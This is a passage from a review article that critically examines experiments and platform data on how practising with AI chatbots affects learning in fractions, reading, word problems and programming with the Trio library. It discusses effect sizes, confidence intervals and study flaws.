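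The evidence against the other explanation, that GPT Base's errors caused the harm, is weaker because the estimate is imprecise. For a practice problem on which GPT Base's reasoning was always wrong, the data are compatible with anything from an extra loss of about 11 points on the matching exam problem to a gain of about 5. For problems it always got right, students with GPT Base scored an estimated 3.5 points below the control group on the exam, a difference that could be due to chance. So this analysis cannot establish that an error-free chatbot would have done the same harm.

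The comparison between GPT Base and GPT Tutor has a similar weakness. GPT Tutor withheld answers and also had access to the correct solutions, and either difference may have helped students. To test whether giving students answers is itself harmful, researchers need an AI system that freely gives correct ones.

### Fraction problems with GPT-5

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments that used such a system. The researchers recruited 1,222 adults in the United States and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each problem and its solution in advance, so a participant only had to type "answer?" to get a correct reply.

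In the first experiment, people worked on 12 fraction problems that got gradually harder, from 5/6 − 1/3 to three-step calculations. One group could consult GPT-5 in a panel beside the problems, and the other worked alone. The panel then disappeared, and everyone had three more problems to solve unaided. People knew from the instructions that the AI would be missing for some problems, but not which ones. After a wrong answer they saw the correct solution, and they could skip any problem by pressing a button. They earned the same amount however well they did.

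The other two experiments followed the same plan with some changes. The table shows the results on the last three problems.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after practice with AI | Solved after practice without AI | Skipped after practice with AI | Skipped after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
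| 3: reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment has a serious flaw. To ensure everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers removed people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. But people in the AI group who could not do fractions could still reach three by asking GPT-5. Together with a simple attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people who worked alone (26 percent) but only 6 of the 191 with AI (3 percent). The AI group therefore probably kept many weak participants of the kind removed from the other group.

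This could explain the entire difference. If the researchers had also removed 26 percent of the AI group, they would have excluded about 44 more people. If those 44 solved none of the final problems, the rest of the AI group solved about 75 percent, almost exactly the same as the people who had worked alone. Zero is an extreme assumption, since one of the final problems was easy, but people who cannot solve three problems out of 12 would probably not have solved many.

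Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in the second experiment. Everyone first did three easy problems without help, and the researchers removed those who got none right. This time they excluded similar shares of both groups, 12 and 13 percent. People who worked alone also had a panel showing the worked solutions to the three easy problems, which everyone had already seen. The panel disappeared before the test.

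With these changes, the difference in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, or from 0.45 to 0.20 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.03 to 0.36). The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant. Among people who had solved all three easy problems, those who had practised with AI solved 78 percent and the others 85 percent, so remaining differences in basic ability are unlikely to explain the gap. The second experiment gives the better estimate, which is about as large as the harm from GPT Base in Turkey. GPT-5 had the right answers, so wrong answers from the AI cannot explain the gap.

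Part of the gap may come from people remembering particular calculations. The first of the final problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, repeated a practice problem exactly, and the second also required adding 2/3 and 1/4. Someone who had worked out that sum a few minutes earlier might remember that it was 11/12. This would be an example of the generation effect and a real benefit of doing the work, but a narrower benefit than getting better at fractions.

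The participants were adults who had presumably learned fractions at school and become rusty. They did not lose the skill in a quarter of an hour. Most likely, those who worked alone refreshed it more than those who asked the AI for answers.

### Giving up sooner

In the third experiment, people read pairs of short texts on the same subject and chose which of four statements described how one author would respond to the other. The questions came from practice material for the SAT, an American college admission test. People answered five questions with or without GPT-5, then three more unaided. On those three, people who had used AI had a solve rate 13 percentage points lower than those who had not, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations.

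The gap may have arisen because the people who had used AI tried less hard. They skipped 8 percent of the questions, counting those they answered in under five seconds, while the others skipped 1 percent. Missed practice seems unlikely to have caused such a large gap, since adults probably don't become much better readers by answering five questions.

Liu and colleagues see this loss of persistence as their most important finding. It also affected the scores, because they counted skipped problems as unsolved. In each of the three experiments, extra skipping accounts for about half of the gap between the groups. Giving up explains at most that much of the gap, because people would have got some of the skipped problems wrong anyway.

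The researchers suggest two reasons why AI might make people give up. After a series of instant answers, people may expect a problem to take only seconds, so ordinary work feels unusually hard. They may also have had no chance to find out what they can do alone. The experiments did not test either idea. One simpler possibility is that people were annoyed to lose a useful tool halfway through a task. In the second and third experiments the other group also lost a panel, but it held only familiar solutions or general tips, so they lost little of use.

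Participants also got the same money for skipping a problem as for solving it, which made it easy to give up, so a small drop in motivation could have a visible effect. The Turkish students' exam counted towards their grades, so they had good reason to try, but those who had used GPT Base still did worse. Reduced persistence is therefore unlikely to explain all the harm from practising with AI.

The evidence that AI reduces persistence is mixed. The difference in skipping was statistically significant in the first experiment, which had the flawed exclusions, and in the small reading experiment. It was not significant in the second experiment, which was the largest. All three experiments measured skipping within minutes of taking the AI away. Liu and colleagues warn that such effects could build up over months or years of daily use, but acknowledge they don't know whether the effects last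 even a few hours.

### Asking for hints and asking for answers

After the second experiment, participants in the AI group reported how they had used the AI. Most (61 percent) had mainly asked for answers, 27 percent had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12 percent had not used it. Those who had asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as the group without AI (77 percent). Participants who had asked for answers also skipped more problems (13 percent) than those who had asked for hints (5 percent).

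Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison was not randomised and supports hints less strongly than it seems to. The people who ignored the AI practised without it, just like the group that never had it, yet they solved 89 percent of the final problems, 12 points more than that group. Since both had practised in nearly the same way, most of that difference must come from the kind of people who choose to ignore an AI assistant. The 11-point gap between those who asked for hints and those who asked for answers could also come from differences between the people who made each choice.

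The groups scored similarly on the three easy problems at the start, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that they were equally able. But three one-step problems can hardly distinguish a person who is comfortable with fractions from one who just gets by, and they don't measure whether someone enjoys a challenge.

Maier and colleagues found the same pattern in their own fractions experiment. People who asked for the full answer on 10 percentage points more of the problems had 32 percent lower odds of answering correctly on the unaided test. This estimate adjusts for people's confidence in doing the task without AI, but the same caution applies. People who were less confident, or who enjoyed thinking less, asked for more answers and also did worse on the test.

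The logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* came closer to a fair comparison because the researchers randomly varied how many points people lost for getting help. The 124 participants worked out the order of six objects from a set of clues. Some had no AI, while others could ask it where one object belonged, losing either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request. People made 6.7 requests on average with the smaller deduction and 3.3 with the larger one.

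All three groups became faster at solving puzzles unaided. The number of objects they placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. We would expect this order if help displaced practice, but the difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups could easily be due to chance. The groups were equally accurate on the final puzzles, though the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle and the no-AI group about 92. The amount of reasoning people did themselves predicted how much they improved, but how often they asked for help did not.

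AI help can also be much better than no help. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people across four areas of mathematics. People who got ChatGPT's hints gained 17 percent on average, while those with no help gained less than 2 percent. Gains from hints written by human tutors did not differ significantly from gains from ChatGPT's hints.

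That result seems to conflict with the one from Turkey, where GPT Tutor did not improve exam scores. But the Turkish control group had a textbook and notes, and had heard a teacher's explanation a few minutes earlier. Hints may help people who would otherwise be stuck, but add little for students who already have other good sources of help.

Hints are plausibly better for learning than full answers, but these mathematics studies don't establish it. The Turkish experiment came close to a direct test, but its two versions of the AI also differed in accuracy. A direct test would randomly assign people to one of two equally accurate AIs, one that gives only hints and one that gives full answers. The case for hints does fit the finding that chess players lost most by asking for moves they could have found themselves.

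### Feedback on one's own use of AI

If an AI tutor withholds answers, students can get them from another chatbot. Maier and colleagues therefore left the answers available and tried to change what people asked for. In August 2026, they ran a fractions experiment with 704 participants in the United Kingdom, using ten practice problems and a six-problem test. The assistant gave guidance by default and the full answer only on request.

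After each problem, some participants got feedback on how they had used the assistant. A language model wrote this feedback from their chat log. The feedback described what they had asked for, explained what that meant for their own practice and suggested something to notice about their understanding on the next problem. A chart showed how much of the work they and the assistant had each done. The feedback did not tell them how much help to ask for.

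Other participants earned more points for relying less on the assistant. A correct answer was worth 10 points if they worked alone or asked only for guidance, 5 if they asked for an intermediate result, and 1 if they asked for the full answer. The points had no cash value. Another group got both the feedback and the points.

| Group | Practice problems with a request for the full answer | Test score |
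|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 65% |
| AI only | 18% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 67% |
| AI with points | 15% | 58% |
| AI with feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

The main analysis compared the two groups that got feedback with the two AI groups that did not. Feedback cut the odds of asking for the full answer to a problem by 53 percent and raised the odds of a correct answer on the test by 51 percent. In the raw averages, the groups with feedback scored about 5 or 6 points higher on the test.

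Both results are borderline. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 1.00 for requests and from 0.98 to 2.33 for test answers. Maier and colleagues count both results as statistically significant because they used one-sided tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. They registered this plan before collecting the data, so they did not choose it to suit the results. With the more usual two-sided test, both results would have narrowly missed the 5 percent threshold.

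People who practised with AI and feedback also did only about as well as those who practised without AI, and those who had AI but no feedback did not do reliably worse than that. The experiment therefore did not clearly find the harm that the feedback was meant to remedy. A more informative test would try the feedback where the harm is larger, for instance with an assistant that gives full answers straight away.

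The feedback seems to have worked mainly by breaking the habit of asking for one full answer after another. About as many people asked for at least one full answer with feedback as without it. But after asking for one, people without feedback asked for the next one too 70 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people with feedback. Those who got feedback were no better at predicting their own test scores, so it may have served more as a reminder than as a way to learn how much they knew.

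There was no good evidence that the risk of losing points changed either outcome. People who could lose points used the assistant on fewer problems, but most of their requests were still for full answers. They may have avoided useful guidance as well as answers, even though they lost no points for guidance.

It is unclear whether feedback would keep working over time. Many of the chess players knew that asking for moves was bad for their game but still asked more often as the weeks passed. Similarly, students who hesitate when they see a message during ten fraction problems may find it easy to ignore by the end of a school year.

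### Word problems and graph problems on ALEKS

These experiments lasted from 15 minutes to a few lessons. Rismanchian and colleagues looked for effects over several years in the records of ALEKS, the online platform where students' word-problem results fell after ChatGPT's release. More than four million students a year practise mathematics or take tests on it.

The records do not show who used AI, so the researchers compared word problems with graph problems. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds. This was much harder with graph problems, which required students to read a graph and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen relative to graph problems after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. A change in the platform or the students should have affected both kinds more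 equally.

The researchers analysed 3.2 million practice records from 2015 to 2025. In the 11 quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 26.9 percent relative to graph problems (95 percent confidence interval 19 to 34 percent). The relative fall was 31.3 percent for high school students and 9.0 percent for middle school students, with no detectable change for fifth graders. Before ChatGPT's release, older students' time on word problems had been rising slightly relative to graph problems, so the fall does not continue an earlier trend.

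Response times in college placement tests point to AI use more directly. Students take some of these tests under supervision and others at home. They became 11.6 percent quicker at word problems relative to graph problems at home, but there was no change under supervision. If students had become more efficient, they should have been quicker under supervision too. This is strong evidence that many students were using AI at home.

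Students can spend less time studying without learning less, as the experiments with worked examples in algebra showed. The claim that AI reduced what students know therefore depends on their test results.

Rismanchian and colleagues analyzed 6,698 answers to 66 questions in supervised placement tests from 2020 to 2025. ALEKS normally picks each question to suit the student, which would distort the comparison, so they used only questions that the platform had inserted at random. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell 25 percent relative to the odds for a graph problem. That figure is the end point of a steady decline fitted to the data over 11 quarters, so the average difference between the years before and after ChatGPT was smaller.

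This result is much less certain than the fall in study time. The confidence interval runs from a 2 percent reduction to a 44 percent reduction, and the p-value is 0.037, not far below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers also randomly relabelled which questions counted as word problems 1,000 times. Chance alone produced a difference as large as the real one in 5.6 percent of these trials, or 2.7 percent when they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty. In a model with a single drop after ChatGPT instead of a steady decline, the odds fell by 18 percent, which could also be due to chance.

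Even if the decline is real, AI may not be the cause. The study times come from students in mathematics courses and the test results from new college students, so the two can't be matched for individual students. A connection is plausible because students typically take a first placement test at home, practise on ALEKS and then take the test again, and the analysis used the second test. But no one knows whether the students who got word problems wrong had used AI when they practised.

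The pandemic had disrupted part of the schooling of many students who took the test in 2024 or 2025. If that harmed their ability to read and set up word problems more than their ability to use graphs, their supervised scores would have fallen even if AI had no effect. The researchers got nearly the same result when they left out the quarters from early 2020 to mid-2021, but this excludes only the tests taken in those months, not later tests taken by students whose schooling had suffered.

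Rismanchian and colleagues rely heavily on a contrast between supervised and unsupervised tests. On unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85 percent relative to graph problems. They argue that AI could both lower results under supervision and raise them at home, while a change in the curriculum or in the students could not. But students who look up answers during a test at home will score higher whether or not AI has harmed their learning. The rise at home is good evidence that students used AI during tests, but the fall under supervision could still have a separate cause.

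Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, and the fifth, Rismanchian, has been an intern there, as they disclose in the paper. The company has an interest in what people believe about AI and supervised testing, though it gains little from a finding that students now learn less from its word problems. Outside researchers can request the anonymised data, but a replication on another company's platform would be more convincing.

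The records also do not show whether students lost a skill or never learned it. A new college student who gets a word problem wrong may never have learned to solve such problems, or may have learned at 15 and then let a chatbot do them for three years. Comparing word problems with graph problems will become less useful because newer AI systems can read images and operate a web browser, so they can do the graph problems too.

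## Software developers learning a new library with AI

Software developers keep learning new tools throughout their careers, often on work that others are waiting for. If an AI assistant does that work, a developer can hand in a working program and still know little about the tool. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran an experiment to test whether developers learn less when they have such an assistant. Tamkin works at Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, and Shen did the research on a fellowship there.

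Fifty-two developers, recruited through an online work platform, took part for 150 dollars each. All had programmed in Python for more than a year and still used it at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a Python library (ready-made code that programmers build into their own programs). Anthropic's summary of the study describes the participants as mostly junior engineers, though more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

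### Two tasks in Trio

Trio is for programs that do several things at once. A program that downloads 100 web pages wastes a lot of time if it waits for each page to arrive before requesting the next. With asynchronous programming, it can send the other requests while it waits. Programmers find this harder than ordinary code because they have to keep track of which jobs are running, where the results go and what happens if one job fails.

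In one task, the developers wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program kept running. They had to start several jobs inside a "nursery", Trio's name for a block of code that waits until all its jobs have finished. In the other task, they wrote a function that looked up records and handled missing ones. A job in a nursery does not return its result directly, so they also had to store the results somewhere, such as in a list.

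Everyone began with a short Python exercise without AI and then had up to 35 minutes for the two Trio tasks. They got instructions, some starting code and a brief explanation of the concepts needed, and they could search the web. Shen and Tamkin also gave a randomly chosen half of them a chat assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. It could see the developer's code and write a complete, correct solution to either task on request. The researchers told everyone to work as fast as possible. According to Anthropic, they also told everyone that a quiz would follow.

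The quiz had 14 questions worth 27 points, and developers took it without AI. They had to predict what code would do, find faults, and answer questions about concepts, such as what happens to a parent task when one of its child tasks fails. Shen and Tamkin left out code writing to avoid penalising small syntax errors, which a web search can fix. The quiz therefore measured whether developers understood Trio well enough to check code, not whether they could write a Trio program by themselves.

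### Quiz scores and time

The developers with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it averaged 67 percent, a difference of 0.738 standard deviations (p = 0.010). If the assistant made no difference to learning, a gap at least this large would occur in about one experiment in a hundred. But each group had only 26 people, so the estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a loss of about 0.2 to 1.3 standard deviations.

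Anthropic reports that the AI group scored "17% lower", and *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on AI and practice in elite skills, repeats the figure as a 17 percent reduction. But 17 is the difference in percentage points between the groups' scores of 67 and 50 percent, so the AI group scored about a quarter lower in relative terms. The published figures also differ slightly. Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, and a chart in Anthropic's summary shows the group without AI at about 65 percent, which fits the smaller gap.

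Neither figure measures what share of their learning the AI group lost, because nobody took the quiz before the tasks. Experienced programmers could probably have answered some questions without having seen Trio. If both groups would have scored 25 percent beforehand, the AI group gained 25 percentage points and the other group gained 42, so the AI group learned about 40 percent less.

Developers without AI scored higher on average at every level of coding experience. The gap was largest on questions about debugging and smallest on questions about reading code, though Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison. The groups were not perfectly matched. Six developers without AI got full marks on an earlier test of asynchronous programming, compared with three in the AI group, while the AI group was faster at the opening exercise. Adjusting for that speed hardly changed the gap in scores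 (0.725 standard deviations), but Shen and Tamkin report no adjustment for earlier knowledge.

The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This probably understates the time AI saved, since four developers without it ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with it finished. Talking to the assistant also used up much of the time some people saved, with several spending up to 11 minutes writing questions.

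The software engineer Sean Goedecke points out in *How does AI impact skill formation?* that about half of the AI group retyped at least some of the assistant's code by hand, and that the rest were 25 percent faster than people without AI. That comparison leaves slow people out of the AI group but not the other group, so it isn't a fair estimate of the time saved. But developers who paste code instead of retyping it would probably save more time than the average in this experiment.

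The nine people who retyped the assistant's code did about as well on the quiz as the nine who pasted it. Retyping takes longer, but the developer still does not decide what to write, so the generation effect gives no reason to expect better learning.

These developers judged their learning fairly well, unlike the physics students who felt they had learned more from a lecture. Those without AI correctly said they had learned more. Some in the AI group regretted how they had worked. One wrote, "By using the AI assistant, I feel like I got lazy."

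### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by what they asked for, how often they asked and how much code they wrote themselves. They found six patterns, which covered 24 of the 26 people.

| Pattern | What the developers did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
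| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then left the coding to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Iterative debugging | Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation of it together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Code, then questions | Got the code first, then asked about it until they understood it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

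The 12 people in the bottom three rows averaged 69 percent, about the same as the developers without AI. The other 12 averaged 33 percent. These results don't establish that developers can use AI without losing anything as long as they ask it to explain.

The experiment cannot prove this because, as in the fractions experiments, people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who already understood asynchronous programming could ask a precise question and write the code, while someone who was lost may have had little choice but to ask for a solution. The four who started with questions and later handed over the coding may have done so because the questions hadn't helped. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* notes, random assignment supports a causal claim about the average effect of AI in this experiment, but the comparison between patterns of use is only descriptive. Anthropic also says the analysis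 does not establish a causal link.

Comparing the better half of the AI users with everyone who worked alone is also unfair, because the better half of the group without AI would have scored well above 67 percent. The groups are tiny, and individual scores varied by roughly 20 percentage points around the average, so where two people scored 86 percent, two others working the same way could easily have scored 70.

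Asking for explanations does not seem to be enough to protect learning. Of the 25 AI users with a recording, 21 asked for at least one explanation, and the group made 79 requests for explanations and 51 for code. They still scored much lower on average than the developers without AI. If explanations do protect learning, the effect probably depends on what else the developer leaves to the assistant.

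Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) found a similar pattern in *AI Meets the Classroom*, which reports two laboratory experiments in which students learned to code with or without a chatbot. Access to the chatbot had no significant effect on learning overall. Students who asked it for explanations understood each topic better, while those who asked for solutions got through more topics but understood each one less well.

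These students also chose what to ask, so the agreement between the studies makes the association more believable but doesn't show what causes it. Lehmann and colleagues found that the chatbot helped students who already knew more and harmed those who knew less, which lends some support to the suspicion that prior knowledge explains part of the difference between the six patterns.

### Learning from errors

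Shen and Tamkin think that the developers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the typical AI user. Twelve people got through both tasks without an error, and ten of them had the assistant.

Some errors were misspelled names, but fixing others could teach a developer how Trio works. In Python, for instance, programmers have to put *await* before a call to an asynchronous function. If they forget it, the function never runs and a warning appears. Developers also got an error if they called a function themselves instead of handing it to Trio to start. To fix either mistake, they had to understand how Trio runs jobs, which the quiz also covered. The AI users ran into errors of this kind much less often.

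The explanation fits both the large gap on questions about finding faults and the research on productive failure, in which students attempt a problem before the lesson.

In *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, the programmer jenniferplusplus doubts that errors or time spent on the task were what taught people. The developers who kept going back to the AI to fix problems in their code took 31 minutes, longer than any other group of AI users, yet they had the lowest scores of all.

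This is a good objection to the idea that encountering errors is helpful in itself. But Shen and Tamkin stress solving errors independently, and these developers left that to the assistant. Developers who asked the assistant only about concepts also ran into many errors, but they fixed them on their own and scored 65 percent.

It is unclear how much of the benefit came from fixing errors. Developers without AI also wrote all their own code and spent more time actively coding, so they might have learned as much from writing it as from repairing it. Researchers could separate the two effects by having everyone write their own code and giving only some people an assistant that repairs it.

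### Cheating, time pressure and ordinary tools

Shen and Tamkin had trouble keeping people in the comparison group from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35 percent of that group used it anyway. In the next, about 25 percent did, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to a different recruitment platform and required screen recordings, which they used to check that nobody in the comparison group used AI during the tasks and that nobody used it for the quiz. Cheating is therefore unlikely to explain the result of the main experiment. If some people did cheat on the tasks, for instance with a phone, the true effect of AI is probably larger than the measured one. But the pilots are a reason to be cautious about online experiments without such checks.

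A later pilot with 20 people found a loss of 1.7 standard deviations, more than twice the loss in the main experiment. The developers without AI had wasted time on Python syntax unrelated to Trio, and only 60 percent of them finished. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints before the main experiment. Chance probably also explains part of the difference between the two experiments, since very small studies often produce extreme results.

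According to jenniferplusplus, the comparison was still unfair. The developers worked on a browser-based platform built for job interviews, which seems to have had no code completion or other normal aids. In effect, the experiment compared people with and without a tool, under time pressure that was harder on those without one.

This makes the experiment less like ordinary work, but it does not easily explain why the people with worse tools learned more, since stress and wasted time should have lowered their scores. A more serious version of the objection is that if ordinary tools had completed some of their code, developers without AI might have practiced less and learned less, which would have narrowed the gap.

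The instruction to work quickly may have mattered more for the AI users, since they could save time by skipping the learning. They also got the same fee whatever they scored. Shen and Tamkin acknowledge that participants had less reason to learn Trio than if they had needed it for their jobs. A developer who expects to use a library for the next year might ask the assistant more questions or read its code more carefully. But many developers also face deadlines and may not know whether they will need a library again.

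### Remembering the code two days later

Developers took the quiz immediately after the tasks, and Anthropic says the study leaves open whether quiz scores predict longer-term skill. An immediate test can mislead, because in Roediger and Karpicke's experiments the method that led to better long-term retention produced worse results after five minutes.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026) gave computer science students the same quiz twice and analysed results from 55 students. The students had 30 minutes for three short programming tasks in C. Some could use ChatGPT, and the others could use Google with its AI features turned off.

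| Measure | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programming tasks | 89% | 69% |
| Quiz straight afterwards | 41% | 53% |
| Same quiz 48 hours later | 39% | 52% |

The gap did not close over two days, so the Trio result is less likely to have been only a brief after-effect. But the delay was not a demanding test, because neither group forgot much. Answering the questions the first time was practice at recalling the material, which may have slowed forgetting in both groups.

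This quiz also measured something narrower than programming skill. It mixed general questions with questions about the students' own solutions, and for one question they had to recall a line of their code. Right after the tasks, 85 percent of the students without AI recalled the line accurately, compared with 48 percent of those with ChatGPT. People remember less of what they did not write, and a student can forget a line and still know how to write another like it.

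The students without AI also worked longer, about 24 minutes compared with 16. Contractor and Reyes (2026) point out in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* that when people choose how long to work, a study's result combines the effect of spending less time with the effect of learning less in the same time. The two groups in the Trio experiment took nearly the same time, so differences in time explain less of its result.

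### From one hour with Trio to years at work

None of the developers in the experiment had used Trio before, so they had no skill in it to lose. Shen and Tamkin refer to an "erosion" of understanding and debugging skills, but their experiment is good evidence of failure to acquire a skill, not of experienced programmers getting worse at what they already know.

The study also covers only about an hour of work. Shen and Tamkin note that skills develop over months or years, and they call for studies of new workers in real companies. A developer who uses Trio every week will have many more chances to learn it, and may catch up when the assistant cannot fix a problem, or may keep handing each new task to the assistant and never learn Trio.

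Goedecke argues that people who learn less from each task may still learn more overall if AI lets them do more tasks. Someone who learns 75 percent as much per task would learn the same amount overall by completing a third more tasks. The AI users in this experiment were nowhere near that much faster, though they might be on familiar work. Students in the study by Lehmann and colleagues did cover more topics when they asked for solutions. But shallow knowledge of several libraries doesn't prepare a developer to explain a failure that requires expert knowledge of one.

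GPT-4o was already an old model when the study came out, and Goedecke wonders whether developers would have had fewer problems with a better one. They probably would have finished faster, but it is less clear that they would have learned more. GPT-4o could already solve both tasks, and a more reliable assistant gives people less reason to study its code. Shen and Tamkin predict a greater loss of learning with agents, which carry out whole coding tasks, because users do not have to think through each question. Consistent with this, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found that students who built a website with an agent understood their own code much less well than students with a limited chatbot.

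### Programming exams with and without AI

Other studies of programming have reported that AI improves students' learning, harms it or makes no difference. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten studies with 1,069 participants, all students. On average, students who learned with AI scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on exams than those who learned without it. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.18 to 0.47, so the true average difference could well be zero.

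The results varied far more than chance would explain. The rules of the exam accounted for the variation, but the programming language, the length of the study, the students' level of education and the type of AI tool did not.

| Exam rules for students who had learned with AI | Studies | Average effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI barred | 7 | −0.06 | −0.36 to 0.24 |
| AI allowed | 3 | 0.76 | 0.24 to 1.28 |
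| All studies | 10 | 0.14 | −0.18 to 0.47 |

This difference explains about 45 percent of the variation between results that was not due to chance. Suppose two classes have learned equally well, one with ChatGPT and one without. On an unaided exam, both average 60 percent, and a researcher reports that ChatGPT had no effect. If the ChatGPT class can use ChatGPT during the exam and averages 85 percent, another researcher reports a large improvement in learning. The students know the same amount in both cases, but the second exam measures the ChatGPT class's performance with a tool that the other class does not have.

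The overall average of 0.14 has no clear meaning because it depends on how many of the available studies allowed AI during the exam. Three more studies that allowed it, with similar results, would have roughly doubled the average without any student having learned more. An exam with AI can be useful for measuring how well people work with AI, but then both groups should have it.

The figure of 0.76 is also shaky because it comes from only three studies, and Maier and colleagues rated the risk of bias as high in two of them and critical in the third. Some of the apparent benefit may come from weak methods as well as from AI in the exam. More than half of the variation between studies remains unexplained, so the exam rules don't explain all the differences in results.

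The average of −0.06 is compatible with a moderate harm or a small benefit, so it does not show that learning with AI is harmless. The effects also differed widely between studies. Based on the reported figures, the true effect in a particular setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.7. The loss of 0.74 in the Trio experiment, which came out too late for the meta-analysis, is within that range, near the bottom.

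There are good reasons to expect a larger loss in the Trio experiment than in a typical course. Most of the pooled studies took place in courses, where students usually have teachers and other exercises, and many of the researchers did not control how much AI the students used. The developers had little to learn from except the two tasks, and their assistant could do both. Before an exam, students can also review the work they let ChatGPT do for them, while the developers took the quiz right after the tasks.

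## Students learning an unfamiliar topic with a chatbot

The developers in the Trio experiment were practising a skill, and their assistant could do the practice for them. Students also use chatbots to understand unfamiliar subjects. In an experiment at an American college, ordinary ChatGPT helped them do this. In another experiment, at a Brazilian university, students who had studied with ChatGPT remembered less several weeks later.

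### Thirty-five minutes with ChatGPT

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes had 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College study blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR. The students received a short introductory text and had up to 35 minutes to learn about their topic and write an essay of about 500 words. In each time slot, the researchers randomly divided the students between two computer rooms and randomly chose which room could use ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Students in the other room could search the web but not use AI.

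Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later they answered ten more and wrote another essay on the same topic, again without help. They had not known about this second round, and none reported studying for it. All but six of the 211 students came back, so dropout is unlikely to have distorted the results.

| Unaided measure | Average without AI | Gain with access to AI | Gain in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval |
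|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 | 0.04 to 0.53 |
| Test a week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 | −0.01 to 0.44 |
| Essay a week later | 4.5 out of 10 | 0.3 points | 0.24 | −0.03 to 0.51 |

The gain was about a third of a question on the first test and four tenths of a question on the second. Both later results narrowly miss statistical significance, so the evidence for a lasting benefit is only suggestive. About a third of the students with access to ChatGPT never used it. If access made no difference to those students, the gain among the rest was about 0.41 standard deviations at first and 0.30 a week later.

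Cheating may explain part of the gain on the first test. Students who were allowed ChatGPT were about 10 percentage points more likely to admit using forbidden help during that test. Excluding everyone who admitted it reduces the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations. The second test's result is more trustworthy because nobody admitted cheating and the supervisors saw none. The published intervals treat students as independent, though a disturbance in one room could have affected everyone in it.

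Both groups spent nearly 33 minutes on the task. Students with ChatGPT shifted about 5 percent of that time, or less than two minutes, from writing to reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes consider this one reason for the gain, but the shift was so small that ChatGPT's explanations probably mattered more.

The students with ChatGPT rated their own knowledge no higher than the others did. The students without ChatGPT had much more faith in it. On average, they thought it would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points, more than six times the measured effect.

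### Explanations and finished essays

A research assistant read the students' conversations with ChatGPT and sorted the students by whether ChatGPT had worked with them, mostly by explaining concepts, or had done the work for them. The table shows the difference, in standard deviations, between each group and all the students who had no AI.

| What ChatGPT did | Students | Test on the same day | Test a week later | Essay written with AI | Unaided essay a week later |
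|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked with the student | 46 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Both | 20 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Did the work | 7 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 1.50 | −0.14 |

The students who had ChatGPT do the work handed in by far the best essays, but their advantage was gone a week later. We would expect this if delegation improves the essay but teaches the student little. However, this group had only seven students, so their result on the later test is compatible with anything from a loss of one standard deviation to a gain of half of one. It is also uncertain which students belong in the group, because a language model that sorted the same conversations put 18 students in it.

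Students chose how to use ChatGPT, as in most of the studies that compare hints with answers. Weak prior knowledge does not seem to explain why seven students delegated here, because they had scored higher than the others on an initial test. They may have been less interested in the topic. The 20 students who had ChatGPT both explain the topic and write some of the text did about as well later as those who used it only for help, so letting it write was not obviously harmful.

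### Tutoring gain and delegation loss

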